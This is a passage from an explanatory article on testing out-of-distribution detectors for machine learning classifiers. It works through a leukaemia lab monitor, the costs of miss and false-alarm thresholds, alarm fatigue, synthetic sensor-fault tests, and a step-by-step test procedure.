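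Over six months, the monitor flagged 26 of 874 samples (3%). In 17 of the flagged samples, more than 40% of the cells were leukaemia cells, a proportion rare in the training data. The other nine contained different cancers or unusual cell types. Every alarm therefore had an identifiable cause, but the network is unlikely to miss disease in a sample full of leukaemia cells.

The network alone missed 13 positive samples, 12 of which had cells unlike those of typical cases. A sample counted as missed only if the network found fewer than 20 abnormal cells in it, which should almost never happen when more than 40% of the cells are abnormal. If the network missed no samples above 40%, at most nine of the 13 missed samples can have triggered an alarm, so at least four did not.

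A technologist reviews every sample, so the laboratory doesn't rely on the monitor to catch such errors. The review takes about 4 minutes, instead of the 10 needed without the network. Senior staff also rechecked 84 randomly chosen samples that had been reported as negative and found one mistake. Checking accepted inputs at random can reveal errors that trigger no alarm.

### What do misses and false alarms cost?

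A stricter threshold usually catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms. The earlier stream of 100,000 inputs, 100 of them unfamiliar, can illustrate this with two possible thresholds (again with invented rates).

| Threshold | Unfamiliar inputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 95%, flags 5% of familiar inputs | 5 | 4,995 |
| Lenient: catches 70%, flags 0.5% of familiar inputs | 30 | about 500 |

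The strict threshold prevents 25 misses but causes about 4,500 extra false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does more harm than about 180 false alarms. If 1 in 100 inputs were unfamiliar, the break-even point would fall to about 18 false alarms per miss. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs is a convention for comparing detectors, and it doesn't account for how common unfamiliar inputs are or how harmful each kind of error is.

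*ASAT* argues that in high-risk uses, accepting an unfamiliar input often does more harm than a false alarm. A mistaken diagnosis can injure a patient, while a false alarm may take up a few minutes of a doctor's time. But many false alarms can lead to alarm fatigue, where people pay less attention to the true ones. *From Algorithm to Bedside* discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis. At one large hospital, it raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The program predicts a disease rather than detecting unfamiliar inputs, but frequent alerts from an OOD detector could also cause alarm fatigue among staff.

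### When the synthetic input is a real fault

Some synthetic inputs closely resemble faults that occur in practice, such as dark frames from a covered camera or weights entered in grams. A broken sensor may report zero or its maximum value. Reading a text file with the wrong character encoding turns "é" into "Ã©", and a program can reproduce that error exactly. For faults like these, a synthetic test measures detection of inputs that the system may encounter.

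A synthetic test of sensor failure still has to imitate the failure accurately. A camera with its lens covered records some sensor noise and perhaps a little stray light, so its images aren't perfectly black. Covering the lens and recording a few hundred frames takes little more effort than generating black images. A sensor can also fail by repeating its last reading. Each repeated reading looks normal on its own, so only a check that compares successive readings can catch this failure.

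Surgical smoke naturally blocks part of the camera's view, and Gutbrod and colleagues tested whether detectors could separate smoky frames from clear ones. MSP's AUROC was 32%, so the classifier was usually more confident on the smoky frames, while ViM reached 72%. The smoke often covered only parts of the picture without instruments, which the network had little need to represent. If the network still identified the instrument correctly, accepting the frame was reasonable. A test that places a solid grey block over the middle of the image would provide little information about this kind of obstruction.

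Simple rules can catch many complete failures without a neural network, such as by rejecting a body weight above 500 kg or an image whose pixels are nearly all the same. The synthetic tests should therefore cover the whole system, including these rules. Faults also tend to last, so the system can wait for several flagged inputs in a row before it alerts anyone. A covered camera that records 25 frames a second, for example, produces 1,500 bad frames in a minute. To detect lasting changes, the Mayo Clinic similarly requires at least five samples on the same day to deviate in the same direction. With about seven samples per working day, however, that rule would miss a change that affected only half of them.

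### A test procedure

The following procedure combines synthetic tests with the checks they can't replace.

1. **Define the task.** Decide whether the detector should flag new classes, wrong answers or both. Estimate how often they will occur and what misses and false alarms will cost. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on artificially disturbed control tasks, recommends choosing between good ranking, few false alarms and fast detection in advance, because no single measure covers all three.

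2. **Fix the threshold.** Finish training and tuning first, then set the threshold on held-out familiar data, using the same number format as the final system. Don't change it after seeing the test results. Badea and colleagues wrote down their protocol and locked their classifiers' thresholds before they examined any altered images.

3. **Run several kinds of synthetic input.** Include noise with and without smooth areas, single colours, stripes and any faults the equipment is likely to produce. For text, use random strings of several lengths, repeated characters and encoding errors. Report each kind separately as a pass or a fail, as in the OOD unit tests, along with the number of inputs, since even 400 without a failure leave room for a true acceptance rate of about 0.7%. Leave out any kind used in training or tuning, or label it as a check of the training.

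4. **Add graded series.** Blur, darken, cover or corrupt familiar inputs in small steps. At each step, record both the share flagged and the classifier's accuracy. The detector should begin to flag inputs before accuracy falls too far, but it needn't react to changes that the classifier handles well.

5. **Test natural inputs that are close to the training data.** Use new classes that resemble known ones, and check that no known class appears in the images. Test familiar classes from other cameras, hospitals or writers separately. For each group, count the inputs that the system correctly trusts, wrongly trusts and sends for review.

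6. **Convert the results to the expected conditions.** Calculate the number of false alarms per day and the share of alarms that would be true, for a low and a high estimate of how often unfamiliar inputs occur. If reviewers couldn't handle that many alarms, choose a different threshold or detector and repeat the tests on new data.

7. **Try the detector on live inputs before relying on it.** Let it record alarms for a few weeks without acting on them, and compare the false-alarm rate with the one measured in the laboratory. Afterwards, have people regularly check a random sample of accepted inputs as well as the flagged ones. Repeat the synthetic tests whenever the network, the equipment or the software that prepares the inputs changes.
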